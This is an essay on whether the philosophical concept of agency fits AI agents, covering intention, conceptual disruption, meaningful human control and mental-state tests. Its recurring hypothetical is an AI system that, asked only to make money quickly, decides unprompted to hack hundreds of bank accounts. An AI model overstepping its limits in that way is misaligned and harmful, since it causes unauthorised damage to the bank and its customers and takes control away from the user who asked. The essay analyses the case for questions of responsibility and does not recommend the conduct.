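# Redesigning the concept of an agent for AI systems

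## What "agent" ordinarily means

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. People are the usual example. Since the 1950s, most philosophers writing in English have explained what makes people agents in terms of intention. On this view, people do things on purpose, for reasons they can usually state. Engineers now also use the word for AI systems that plan, use tools and change things in the world with little supervision. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the older concept fits these systems, and about what should follow if it does not.

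Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote the following case for a series of psychology experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. A user asks a general-purpose AI system, of a kind that millions of people use, to "generate money quickly". He does not say how or ask for anything illegal. The system compares several options, chooses to break into bank accounts, and gets into hundreds. The bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

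The AI system may have done this, since it chose the method and carried it out, or the user may have, since his request started the process. It is also possible that nobody did it and the loss merely happened, as a landslide does. Somebody will have to decide whom to sue and what to switch off, but who did it also depends on what acting is, and philosophers have a good deal of theory about that.

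### Doing something and having something happen

You raise your arm to wave at a friend. That night, someone tickles you while you are asleep, and the same arm goes up. A camera might record the same movement both times, but only the wave is something you did. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, this question is the classic way into the subject. Some philosophers reject the subtraction because they doubt that an action is a movement plus some further ingredient.

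The border is not sharp either. People cough, sneeze, blink and blush, and in a weak sense they do these things, but another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes them as usually passive throughout. Harry Frankfurt gives the opposite kind of case, a spider walking across a table. Nobody supposes that the spider has weighed its reasons, but its walking is purposeful, and Frankfurt counted it as a low-level kind of active doing.

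### The broad sense and the standard conception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* first describes the broadest sense of the word, in which an agent is anything that causes a change in something else. Fire, for example, acts on the log it burns. In this sense the bank-account case poses no puzzle, because the AI system, the user and the electricity supply all acted. But this sense doesn't distinguish the wave from the tickle, because the sleeper's arm acts on the bedclothes just as the waver's arm acts on the air.

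Most philosophers use "agent" more narrowly. On the standard conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for a reason. An agent can also act unintentionally. Suppose you come home and turn on the light, which alerts a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar counts as your action because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". On this view, every unintentional action depends on an intentional one, so a being that could never act intentionally could not do anything by accident either.

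In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argues that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. Her example is a man moving his arms up and down. He moves his arms to operate a pump, operates the pump to send water into a house, and sends the water because it is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. Each of these reasons gives a wider description of what he is doing, and he acts intentionally under each description because each is part of how he understands his action.

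If someone asks the man why he is pumping water and he sincerely replies that he was not aware of doing so, his action fails the test, and he was not pumping water intentionally. Anscombe also thought that a person knows what he is intentionally doing without having to observe it, whereas a bystander has to look.

Donald Davidson gave the account that most people now learn first. In 1963 he argued that a reason for acting consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action will bring it about. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. Davidson added that this pair must also cause the action. Larry might also have wanted a cream soda and believed that Gus sold it, without that being why he went. Both pairs would make sense of the trip, but Davidson thought that only the pair that caused it explains it.

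A movement can be caused by a desire and a belief without being intentional, as Davidson himself saw. In his example, a climber wants to be free of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. The mental states have to cause the movement in the right way, and philosophers have never agreed on what the right way is.

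Michael Bratman made a different correction by adding intention to belief and desire. You can want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them, yet not see one for years. You go once you form an intention, which settles whether you will go and leads you to arrange the rest, such as phoning for an appointment and taking the morning off work. Many philosophers now treat intention as a third state of mind that can't be reduced to belief and desire. These disputes leave the standard conception intact, since someone can hold that agents are beings who act intentionally and still reject Davidson's causal account of how they do it.

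### Four uses of one word

The discussion so far has used "agent" in the philosophical sense of something that acts. Engineers, lawyers and moralists use the word in other senses, and discussions of AI often shift between them.

Engineers call a system an AI agent if it is an AI model connected to tools and running in a loop so that it can pursue a task over many steps. This definition describes how the system works and what it can do, and doesn't require it to have beliefs or intentions. Carro and Lagnado borrow a definition of this type from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in which agents are systems that can perform complex, goal-directed actions in many domains with limited outside control.

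In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. If you authorise a broker to bid for a painting in your name, a winning bid binds you. The broker is your agent because you gave them that authority. A person can be capable of acting on purpose without being anyone's agent in this sense.

Finally, a moral agent is one that people can fairly praise or blame for what it does. A two-year-old who throws a cup across the kitchen has acted, and may well have meant to, but few parents would blame the child as they would an adult.

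The AI system in the bank-account case is an agent in the engineering sense because it was built as one. Whether it was the user's agent in law depends on what he authorised and on whether software can fill that role at all. Whether it is a moral agent depends on whether blaming it could be fair. Even if we settled all of this, we might still not know whether the system acted, in the sense that you act when you wave but not when somebody tickles you.

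Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, warn software engineers about this ambiguity. In October 2026 they searched PhilPapers, the main index of academic philosophy, and found 140 papers since 2023 on AI agents or "agentic AI". Some authors take precautions. Mussgnug, for example, uses "AI agent" purely as a technical term, with no suggestion of moral agency. In another passage that Cheong and colleagues quote, the author moves from AI systems that might deserve blame to "intelligent systems, otherwise known as agents", and then to systems that have or could have autonomy. The passage concludes that the notions of action and agency in AI need explaining, and they do, because calling a system an agent in the engineering sense gives no reason to think it could deserve blame.

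### What an AI agent consists of in 2026

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a text. By itself, the model only produces output. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people do not usually call older systems agents if they only recognise handwritten digits or predict the shapes of proteins, since these systems predict or classify things without changing them. An AI agent has other parts that use the model's output to change things outside the model.

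The company that runs the system supplies standing instructions, the user types a request, and a software team often adds a file of rules for how agents should behave in its project, commonly named AGENTS.md. Tools turn the model's output into actions. When the model produces a command in the right format, ordinary software executes it, whether the command is a web search, a piece of code or a payment. Memory holds notes and earlier results for later steps. A program that engineers call a scaffold connects these parts and runs the loop. It passes the instructions and the history to the model, carries out the command that comes back, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. It repeats this until the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text.

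In the bank-account case, the words "generate money quickly" would go in at the start of the loop. At some later turn, the model would produce text proposing to break into accounts. The scaffold would execute the commands that followed, and the money would move many turns after the loop began.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how demanding a task such a loop can handle. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this is not how long the agent can run alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's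 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These gains are largest where a computer can check the answer. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also covered work that calls for judgment, and the models did badly at it. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

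Results from office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths recorded inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam is a commentator who did his own calculations, but the gap is too large to be explained by rounding. Unfortunately, breaking into bank accounts is one of the checkable tasks, because it is clear whether the money has arrived.

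### Where the case strains the standard conception

Larry himself wants the haircut, believes that Gus can provide it, and walks to the barber's. In the bank-account case, the user wants the money, but the AI system works out how to get it and then does so. This division of labour is typical of AI agents. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the agents' goals, while the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. This freedom makes them useful. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination, and would get little from the service if she had to specify every turn.

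Human helpers also pursue goals that other people set. But when an employee takes on a task, we can easily find the employee's own reasons for doing it, such as wages, loyalty or fear of the boss. It is much less clear whether an AI system has any reasons of its own, or any beliefs and desires to make them from, and philosophers' answers depend on what they think a belief is.

If we put Anscombe's question to the user and ask why he is breaking into bank accounts, he can truthfully say that he had no idea he was. Under that description, then, he did nothing intentionally. If we ask the AI system, it may well give an answer of the right form, such as that the user wanted money quickly and this was the fastest way. The man at the pump answers from his own grasp of what he is doing. A language model, however, has learned from many human explanations what such answers look like, so it could produce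 a good one whether or not anything corresponding to it had guided the earlier steps.

Perhaps the break-in was something the user did by accident, like alerting the burglar. He typed his request intentionally, and the break-in was among its consequences. Davidson wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies" and "the rest is up to nature". This fits a light switch well enough, because a switch doesn't survey the alternatives and select one. If the AI system counts as part of nature, the user's action includes emptying the accounts, and he robbed a bank without knowing it. If the system counts as an agent, a second action may begin where it settled on hacking. So we can't use the theory to determine how far the user's action extends until we have decided whether the AI system acted, which is what we wanted to know.

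It is also awkward to call the whole affair a mere happening, because a system in a loop reads the error message and issues a different command, whereas a landslide does not try another route when it meets a wall. But Carro and Lagnado's account is not neutral. They write that the AI "took the initiative" and "decided, autonomously", which are phrases for describing agents. One could describe the same events as a sequence of outputs and executed commands, and a reader who saw only that description might be much less inclined to ask what the system had done.

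Most instances of the problem will be more ordinary than a bank robbery. Cheong and colleagues describe a coding agent that adds a feature to a program. The agent's code also determines how long the feature keeps people's data and whether personal details end up in a log file. A developer reviews the changes and approves them. The approval is certainly intentional, but nobody may have deliberately chosen how long the program now keeps the data.

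## How a technology can break a concept, and how a concept is redesigned

The trouble over "agent" has a well-known precedent in medicine. Patients who stopped breathing used to lose their heartbeat soon afterwards, so doctors seldom had to decide which of the two mattered. In the 1950s hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators, machines that pump air into the lungs, which could keep the heart going in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. As Halsband (2025) describes in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, these patients were dead judging by brain activity and unaided breathing, but alive judging by the heart. Doctors and relatives did not know whether to call them dead or alive, so they did not know whether turning off the ventilator would be killing someone, or whether they were allowed to do it.

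Philosophers of technology call this a conceptual disruption. Samuela Marchiori and Kevin Scharp define it as "an interruption in the normal functioning" of a concept, a cluster of related concepts, or a whole conceptual scheme. Van de Poel (2025) adopts their definition in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* because it emphasizes a failure to function. A concept functions normally when people can use it for their usual purposes. For example, when everyone agreed that a man was dead, his family could bury him and his widow could remarry. After the ventilator was introduced, people still had the word "dead" but could no longer count on agreeing about whether it applied.

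People can also be unsure how to apply a concept that hasn't been disrupted, because they are missing facts about the case. In 2011 physicists measured subatomic particles called neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. The cause was a badly attached cable, and nobody had to rethink what "faster than light" means. Some doubts about AI agents can be settled in the same way. If a bank can't tell whether the user or the AI system issued a command, it needs to look at the log. But the log won't help if people already know what the user and the system each did and still disagree about who robbed the bank.

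### Gaps and conflicts

Some disruptions are gaps, where people need to classify something and none of their concepts fits it closely enough. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) gives the example of an artificial womb. Removing a baby from such a device after forty weeks is not quite giving birth, since birth involves two living beings and this involves only one. We could call it a medical procedure, but that concept is so broad that it also covers pulling a tooth.

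Other disruptions are conflicts involving the assumptions built into a concept. Most concepts have such assumptions, which Marchiori and Scharp call constitutive principles. For example, if someone sincerely told you that dogs are not animals, you would wonder whether they meant the same thing by "dog" as you do. These assumptions can still be false. Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026) explain in *Conceptualising conceptual resilience* that a concept's principles can clash with each other, with the facts, or with people's values.

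Pluto stopped counting as a planet because the concept of a planet clashed with new facts. People had assumed that the sun has only a few planets, until better instruments revealed many objects like Pluto beyond Neptune and astronomers came to expect hundreds more. A clash with values is harder to notice, because the concept seems to fit well. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson worries that we will find it natural to treat humanlike robots as moral patients (beings whose interests count morally), and that this will be bad for government and the economy.

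Philosophers have classified the ventilator case both as a gap and as a conflict. According to Marchiori and Scharp, it began as a conflict and then became a gap. At first, doctors had patients who were dead by one accepted criterion but not by another. Experts removed this conflict by tying death to the brain, but they then had no name for a patient with a beating heart and no brain activity. They introduced the concept of brain death to fill this gap.

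Van de Poel doubts that anyone set out to redefine death. When anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII in 1957 whether a patient in this state was dead, he referred the question back to doctors. The Harvard committee that proposed the concept of brain death in 1968 had to settle practical questions, such as how to treat comatose patients and when surgeons could take their organs. Van de Poel thinks the new concept caught on quickly because the committee kept it separate from the larger question of what death is.

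That larger question is still open. Jahi McMath was declared dead twice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* recounts. Doctors made the first declaration in 2013 under California law, because of the state of her brain, and the second came in 2018 under New Jersey law, because of her heart and breathing. Newer technology makes the question harder. In one method of recovering organs, surgeons restart circulation in a donor's body after a doctor has declared death because the heart had stopped. They deliberately keep the oxygenated blood from reaching the brain so that the declaration still holds, as the Blog of the APA's *The moral life of organs in an age of technological innovation* (2026) explains.

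### Improving a concept and keeping it working

Conceptual engineering is assessing concepts and revising, replacing or dropping them. Unlike conceptual analysts, who study what a word such as "planet" means, conceptual engineers ask what it should mean. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must have cleared other objects from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto has not, and the astronomers introduced the concept of a dwarf planet for it and similar objects.

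Many conceptual engineers want to make concepts better. Hopster and his co-authors cite the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who argues that we should drop "mother" and "father" and say only "parent", because this would help gender equality. In a separate article, Hopster and Guido Löhr point out that people responding to a new technology often want only to adapt their concepts so that these keep doing what they did before, whether or not the concepts get better. For example, the concept of brain death was an improvement only on the confusion that the ventilator had caused, and nobody in 1930 was worse off for lacking it.

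Because of this distinction, anyone who wants to redesign the concept of an agent need only show that people now have trouble using it for purposes they still care about. They don't have to show that it was defective before software began moving money. Adaptation can also mean defending a concept against change, if the pressure to change it comes mainly from careless usage or from companies marketing their products.

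P. F. Strawson argued in the 1960s that replacing a familiar concept with a tidier one changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. His objection still troubles conceptual engineers. Hopster and his co-authors concede that astronomers changed the subject when they redefined "planet", but reply that science was better off discussing the new one. This reply is convincing for planets, because astronomers cared more about sorting objects usefully than about Pluto. It is less convincing for agents, because a bank that has lost millions wants to know who did it, and redefining "agent" to make that question easier to answer won't satisfy the bank.

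Strawson's objection reflects a deeper disagreement about what makes a concept good. Van de Poel separates two approaches to conceptual engineering, one that judges a concept by how well it matches the way the world is divided up and one that judges it by how well it serves the purposes people use it for. He follows the second. A philosopher who believes that agency is a real feature of some beings, as magnetism is of some metals, will reply that software doesn't become an agent because we find it useful to call it one. But even this philosopher has to explain why that feature should matter when people decide whom to blame, and so can't ignore what they use the concept for.

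Perhaps technology leaves our concepts as they were and changes only our conceptions, the ways we interpret and apply them. John Rawls used this distinction in writing about justice. Two people with different conceptions of justice can still argue about whether a tax is just, because they share the concept. If "agent" works the same way, rival theories of agency are competing interpretations of one concept. Otherwise, their supporters may be talking about different things.

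Löhr argues in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023) that philosophers don't need to answer the title's question. In his view, social disruption is caused by a change in what people infer from one concept to another. Suppose people start calling an AI system an agent, conclude that it carried out the break-in, and then conclude that the user is not to blame. The user benefits from these inferences whether or not "agent" has acquired a new meaning. So it makes sense to look first at the inferences people draw from the word.

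### From operational control to meaningful human control

Van de Poel has looked at several published attempts to repair concepts and draws four questions from them:

1. How do people currently understand the concept?
2. What do they use it for, or what do they want to use it for?
3. In what ways does it fail to serve those purposes?
4. What other understanding of it would serve them better?

He suggests that people should then try the new version out and adjust it, which philosophers seldom do.

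His example, taken from Herman Veluwenkamp, is control over self-driving cars. Engineers have a practical interest in this concept because, as *Design for values and conceptual engineering* argues, they can't build technology in accordance with a value unless they have worked out how to understand it. A team that wants to keep drivers in control has to decide whether control means having a brake pedal or something more demanding, because the answer changes the car's design.

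People usually understand control as operational control. A person has operational control over an outcome if and only if they can causally influence it, or could have done so. People care about control over cars because it lowers the risk that drivers impose on others and helps us hold the right people responsible when something goes wrong. Veluwenkamp claims that operational control does not serve these purposes well enough when a car drives itself.

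In March 2019, Jeremy Banner died in a crash while driving his Tesla along a county road in Florida. According to TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*, he had switched on the autopilot only ten seconds earlier. He could have braked or steered, so he had operational control. That control didn't make the road any safer, and it isn't enough to determine whether blaming him would be fair, which depends partly on what he had reason to believe the autopilot could do. The definition is also so broad that the people who wrote the car's software had operational control over the outcome too, and probably whoever designed the junction did as well.

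The proposed replacement, meaningful human control, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments were already using the phrase when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but has neither the information nor the options to affect anything that matters. They also argue that a substantial causal contribution is not enough, since a person can make one without understanding what the system can do.

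They give two conditions instead. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If those people have good reason to care more about a cyclist's life than about arriving on time, the car must slow down when a cyclist appears. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace what the system did back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. In Veluwenkamp's definition, a person has meaningful human control over a system if and only if the system tracks that person's reasons and its design ensures that the tracing condition applies to that person.

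Meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to be steering. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that highly autonomous systems can and should remain under human control, and their two conditions, tracking and tracing, correspond well to the two purposes. A car that tracks the right reasons imposes less risk, and tracing leads to a person who can be held responsible. But meaningful human control is much harder to check. An inspector can test a brake in an afternoon, but to test for tracking, the inspector has to know which reasons are relevant, and whose reasons take priority if the manufacturer and the passenger disagree.

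In the bank-account case, nobody seems to have had meaningful human control. The system responded to the user's wish for money but not to the reasons against stealing it, which any decent user would also have. Perhaps somebody at the company that built it should have foreseen this, or perhaps nobody could have. The concept of meaningful human control therefore describes well what was missing. But it leaves open whether the AI system acted, because Veluwenkamp's definitions both start from an "agent A" who has the control and assume that we can recognise an agent.

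### What people use the concept of an agent for

The same procedure can apply to the concept of an agent, although van de Poel doubts that anyone can design a concept this general. The current understanding among philosophers is the standard conception, which ties agency to intention. People use the concept for at least four purposes.

People use the concept of an agent to explain and predict behaviour. Once you know what Larry wants and believes, you can work out where he is going and what he might do if the barber's is shut. This also works for AI agents, up to a point. If you think of the system in the bank-account case as trying to get money, you will rightly expect it to try another way in when a password fails. But your experience with helpers would also lead you to expect that, when asked for quick money, it wouldn't rob a bank, or would at least tell you first. That expectation may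 be wrong.

Predictions about ability go wrong in a similar way. We would expect a colleague who can do a week of skilled programming to be passable at judging an argument, but the models METR tested were not. So people can still use the concept to make predictions, as long as they leave out much of what they would assume about a person.

People also use the concept to distinguish deeds, such as waving, from events, such as an arm moving when tickled. In humans, two signs of a deed usually occur together. A person picks a means to an end and tries another if it fails, and they do so because of their own beliefs and desires. The AI system in the bank-account case clearly shows the first sign, but philosophers disagree about whether it shows the second. Its position is somewhat like that of the patient on the ventilator, who had a heartbeat but couldn't breathe unaided.

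The comparison only holds while the disagreement lasts. Philosophers who are sure that the system has beliefs and desires will say that it acted, those who are sure that it has none will say that it didn't, and neither group will see a problem with the concept. Disruption also depends on culture. Hopster and his co-authors note that robots would disrupt very little in a community that already ascribes agency to artefacts.

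A third use is finding out who should answer for what happened. When a ball comes through the window, we ask who threw it, and we normally expect that person to explain, apologise or pay. Sometimes somebody else may have to pay, such as a parent for a child's throw or an employer for an employee's mistake, but in those cases we know how to get from the one who acted to the one who pays. In the bank-account case, the AI system chose the method and carried it out, but it has no money to give back. The user may have money, but he didn't choose the method or know about it. When a coding agent decides how long a program keeps people's data, nobody may have noticed that there was a choice. AI systems seem to disrupt this use more than any other, because identifying what acted no longer brings us much closer to somebody who can put things right.

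Finally, people treat agency as a sign that someone holds certain rights. We let adults sign contracts and refuse operations because we think they can decide for themselves. Babies can do neither, yet they have a right not to be hurt, so agency has never been the only basis for rights. Hopster and his co-authors point out that we have two main models of moral status, the reflective human as moral agent and the sentient animal as moral patient, and that intelligent machines don't closely match either. An AI agent that negotiates a price behaves rather like the adult signing a contract, but its skill at bargaining isn't evidence that anything could hurt it.

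With a healthy adult, all of these uses pick out the same person. The woman whose plans explain the theft also committed it, has to answer for it, and has a right to a fair trial. With AI agents, we may be able to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent, while a company answers for the damage and only human beings have rights in the matter. Jennifer Nado, whom van de Poel quotes, thinks that many ordinary concepts are "multitaskers" and that we might do better with a separate concept for each task. Van de Poel replies that general concepts help people cope with new situations and see connections between different parts of life. Splitting up the concept of an agent would prevent some bad inferences, such as concluding that a system has rights because it bargains skilfully, but we would still need a way to decide who should stand trial for a theft.

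### What a new concept would have to do

The old concept may hold up. Marchiori and Sta. Maria call this conceptual resilience, the capacity of a concept to keep serving its functions despite pressure. Concepts can be more or less resilient, and they can be resilient by staying fixed or by adapting. Marchiori and Sta. Maria add that a concept isn't resilient merely because nothing has gone wrong so far, just as a building isn't earthquake-resistant merely because it has never been through an earthquake.

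Their legal example suggests how people might keep the concept of an agent. Liability normally depends on intention or negligence, and courts had trouble with cases in which neither could be proved or needed to be. Lawyers kept the ordinary concept and added strict liability, under which a pet's owner can owe damages without having done anything wrong. Ordinary liability then covered fewer cases but still worked. In the same way, people could keep "agent" for beings with intentions and use "AI agent" for the engineers' systems, provided that they don't assume that what follows from one term also follows from the other. Long arguments about animals, companies and sleepwalkers have already disrupted the concept of an agent, although those cases didn't involve anything that could complete a week's programming on request.

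A proposal to keep, stretch or replace the concept should pass the following tests. The first four come from the uses of the concept, the fifth from Strawson's objection and the last from the idea of resilience. A group of concepts could pass them together, as long as it is clear which concept serves which purpose.

- Prediction: calling something an agent should help people foresee what it will do, without leading them to expect a human being's scruples or range of abilities.
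- Deeds and events: the concept should separate the wave from the tickled arm, and should give a reasoned verdict on the bank break-in from evidence that an investigator could actually obtain. A sense of "agent" that covers fire and the electricity supply is too broad.
- Answering: after a harm, the concept should help people find someone who can explain it, pay for it or prevent the next one. It should not give cover to those who could have prevented this one. Whether a new definition can give anybody a duty they did not already have is a further matter.
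- Rights: nothing should gain or lose rights merely because people have started, or stopped, calling it an agent.
- Familiar cases: adults, small children, animals and companies should come out much as they did before, unless there is a good reason to move them.
- Durability: the concept should survive changes in how engineers build these systems. A definition that mentioned large language models would need replacing as soon as someone built an AI agent out of something else.

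## All-or-nothing tests: mental states and self-maintenance

Philosophers have usually tried to sharpen the concept of an agent by finding something that every agent has and nothing else does. Two candidates keep coming up in the debate about AI. One is a simple kind of mind, consisting of beliefs and goals, and the other is the kind of organisation that lets a living thing maintain itself. Both lead to capacity-based accounts, on which something is an agent because of what it has or can do in itself. Both also treat agency as all-or-nothing, so a thing either passes the test or fails it.

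When you wave to a friend, nobody doubts that you can act, so the only question is whether that movement was an action. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, calls this the problem of action and distinguishes it from the problem of agenthood, which is whether something can act at all. Philosophers writing about healthy adults can assume agenthood, but those writing about AI systems can't. We can distinguish an output a system learned to produce from one caused by a faulty circuit, but that doesn't show that the system acted in either case, just as distinguishing a river's floods from its ordinary flow doesn't show that rivers act.

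Wong describes two ways of settling whether something is an agent. One is to work like a physiologist, starting from clear cases of agents and looking for whatever inside them makes action possible. This risks chauvinism, because anyone who starts from human beings will tend to conclude that agency requires language or a nervous system like ours. The other is to work like a field biologist and watch what the creature does, but this can lead us to count too many things as agents. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people treat even moving geometric shapes as agents. Wong thinks we need both kinds of evidence. If we discovered that nothing inside a system could plausibly support agency, we would stop calling it an agent, however much it behaved like one.

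In one of the 2024 studies that Wong cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time, yet few researchers concluded that GPT-4 was an agent. Wong thinks this was partly because such models did badly at puzzles that test abstract reasoning. In people, broad competence rests on narrower abilities like these, so no one knew how to interpret a model that conversed well but failed the puzzles. Those scores are old, but METR's results show that models' abilities are still uneven.

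### Beliefs, goals and the intentional stance

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple version of the mental-state test. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. If you believe that there is tea in the kitchen and you want some, you go to the kitchen. Nothing in the definition requires the states to be conscious or to be in a brain. List's case that AI systems can pass comes partly from this paper, where he also applies the test to companies and states, and partly from *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024). Put together, it runs as follows:

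1. Anything that has these states and this capacity is an agent.
2. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour well without crediting it with them, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has them.
3. We can't explain the behaviour of some AI systems well without doing so.
4. We therefore have a provisional reason to believe that those systems are agents.

Scientists often conclude that something is real because they need it to explain what they observe. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields for this reason, and List thinks we should treat beliefs and goals the same way. In both cases, a better theory could still change our minds.

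The approach draws heavily on Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances an observer can take towards a system. From the physical stance, you predict what it will do from the laws of physics and its present state. From the design stance, you ignore the physics and rely on what the system is for, as when you expect a thermostat to switch the heating on. From the intentional stance, you work out what it believes and wants. If a mouse runs from a cat, you can predict much of what it will do by supposing that it has seen the cat and is afraid, without knowing anything about its nerves.

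For Dennett, an intentional system is by definition anything whose behaviour we can predict usefully and in quantity from the intentional stance. List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. Suppose we can reliably predict the AI system in the bank-account case by assuming that it wants money. For Dennett, that settles the question of whether it is an agent, but on List's view it might still turn out not to be one, for instance if engineers looked inside and found nothing that stayed constant while it tried one bank after another.

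List answers the objection that the system only multiplies numbers by pointing out that a human being, at one level of description, is only cells, yet we still can't explain how people vote by describing their neurons. Dennett imagined a Martian who could calculate everything from physics alone. Such a Martian could predict every command in the break-in and still miss that the system would have tried a different bank if this one had been closed, a pattern we notice at once.

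According to List, the same reasoning doesn't extend to thermostats or chess computers, because we should credit a thing with choices only if this explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. We can say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but that isn't a better explanation of what it does. A chess computer picks the move that its scoring formula ranks highest, which sounds like pursuing a goal, but we could equally describe it as following a rule that assigns a next position to every position. How much better an explanation has to be is a matter of degree, so the boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests.

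The AI system in the bank-account case probably passes the mental-state test. List holds that a mental state causes an action if the action would not have happened without it, and would still have happened with it in slightly different circumstances. An investigator could check both conditions by running the system again with a different goal, such as tidying the user's files, and then with the same goal and different banks. If the break-ins stop when the goal changes and continue when only the banks change, the goal explains them better than a transcript of the computer's arithmetic would.

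It is harder to establish whether the system has anything like a belief. Critics point out that a language model may change its answer when someone rewords the question, as if it had no settled view and only produced likely text. List cites a reply by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that an accurate picture of the world may help a model predict text, so training it to predict text could produce beliefs as a by-product. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark looked for such a picture and found individual artificial neurons that tracked places and times.

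However, that is evidence that the system has a map, not that it has a goal. In the bank-account case, the user supplied the goal as a line of text. If someone deleted that line partway through the task, the system might well lose track of what it was doing, but people also sometimes go upstairs and forget why.

Sven Nyholm objects that robots and similar systems don't act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. List compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant rather than absent. The comparison fits AI agents better than chatbots. After the user asked for quick money, he had no further part in choosing the method.

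### Whether the meaning is the system's own

If we explain the break-in by a goal, we have to suppose that something in the system is about money. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such states are about money only for us. Philosophers call aboutness intentionality, and the term covers beliefs and perceptions as well as intentions. If you think there is a dog in the yard, your thought is about the dog whether or not anybody interprets it, and if there is no dog, you are mistaken. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who make and use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken.

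Keshet's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such commitment takes intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Language models, and other systems that work by predicting and sampling tokens, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
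5. Such systems are therefore not morally responsible for anything.

For present systems, List could accept this conclusion about responsibility, since he also thinks that a moral agent needs more than beliefs and goals. The disagreement is over whether a language model's states are about anything in their own right.

Keshet connects responsibility with commitment by contrasting a deliberate lie with harm that someone causes during an epileptic seizure. The contrast is convincing, but there are cases in between. For example, we blame a nurse who forgets to lock the medicine cabinet, though it is hard to see what commitment this lapse expresses.

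The conclusion would follow without the claim about free will, which Keshet includes to answer anyone who thinks that a model chooses freely because its output isn't fixed. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless plan in one run and a burglary in another. Keshet is right that random selection doesn't make anyone the author of the result.

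But if the AI system chose to rob the bank, it could have made that choice over many tokens rather than in the lottery that picks each one. Engineers can switch the lottery off, so that the software always takes the most probable token, and a system could still write out several plans, compare them and carry one out. We can't rule out that this is a choice by examining how the software picks a single token, just as we can't show that people don't choose by examining a single nerve cell. Keshet replies that even models that reason step by step don't recognise reasons as reasons. That depends on whether the steps mean anything to the model, so the argument ends up depending on whether the model has intrinsic intentionality.

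Keshet denies this to language models largely because of how engineers train them. The models learn to predict the next token in human text, which rewards matching statistical regularities rather than truth, and their symbols connect only to other symbols. This describes the first stage of training well. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes later stages, in which a model attempts problems itself and training adjusts it according to how good its attempts were. An AI agent also gets feedback from sources other than text, such as when a bank's computer blocks it for sending the wrong password.

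What a process selects for doesn't determine what it will produce. Natural selection favours reproduction, not truth, yet it produced creatures that know things, such as where the dog is.

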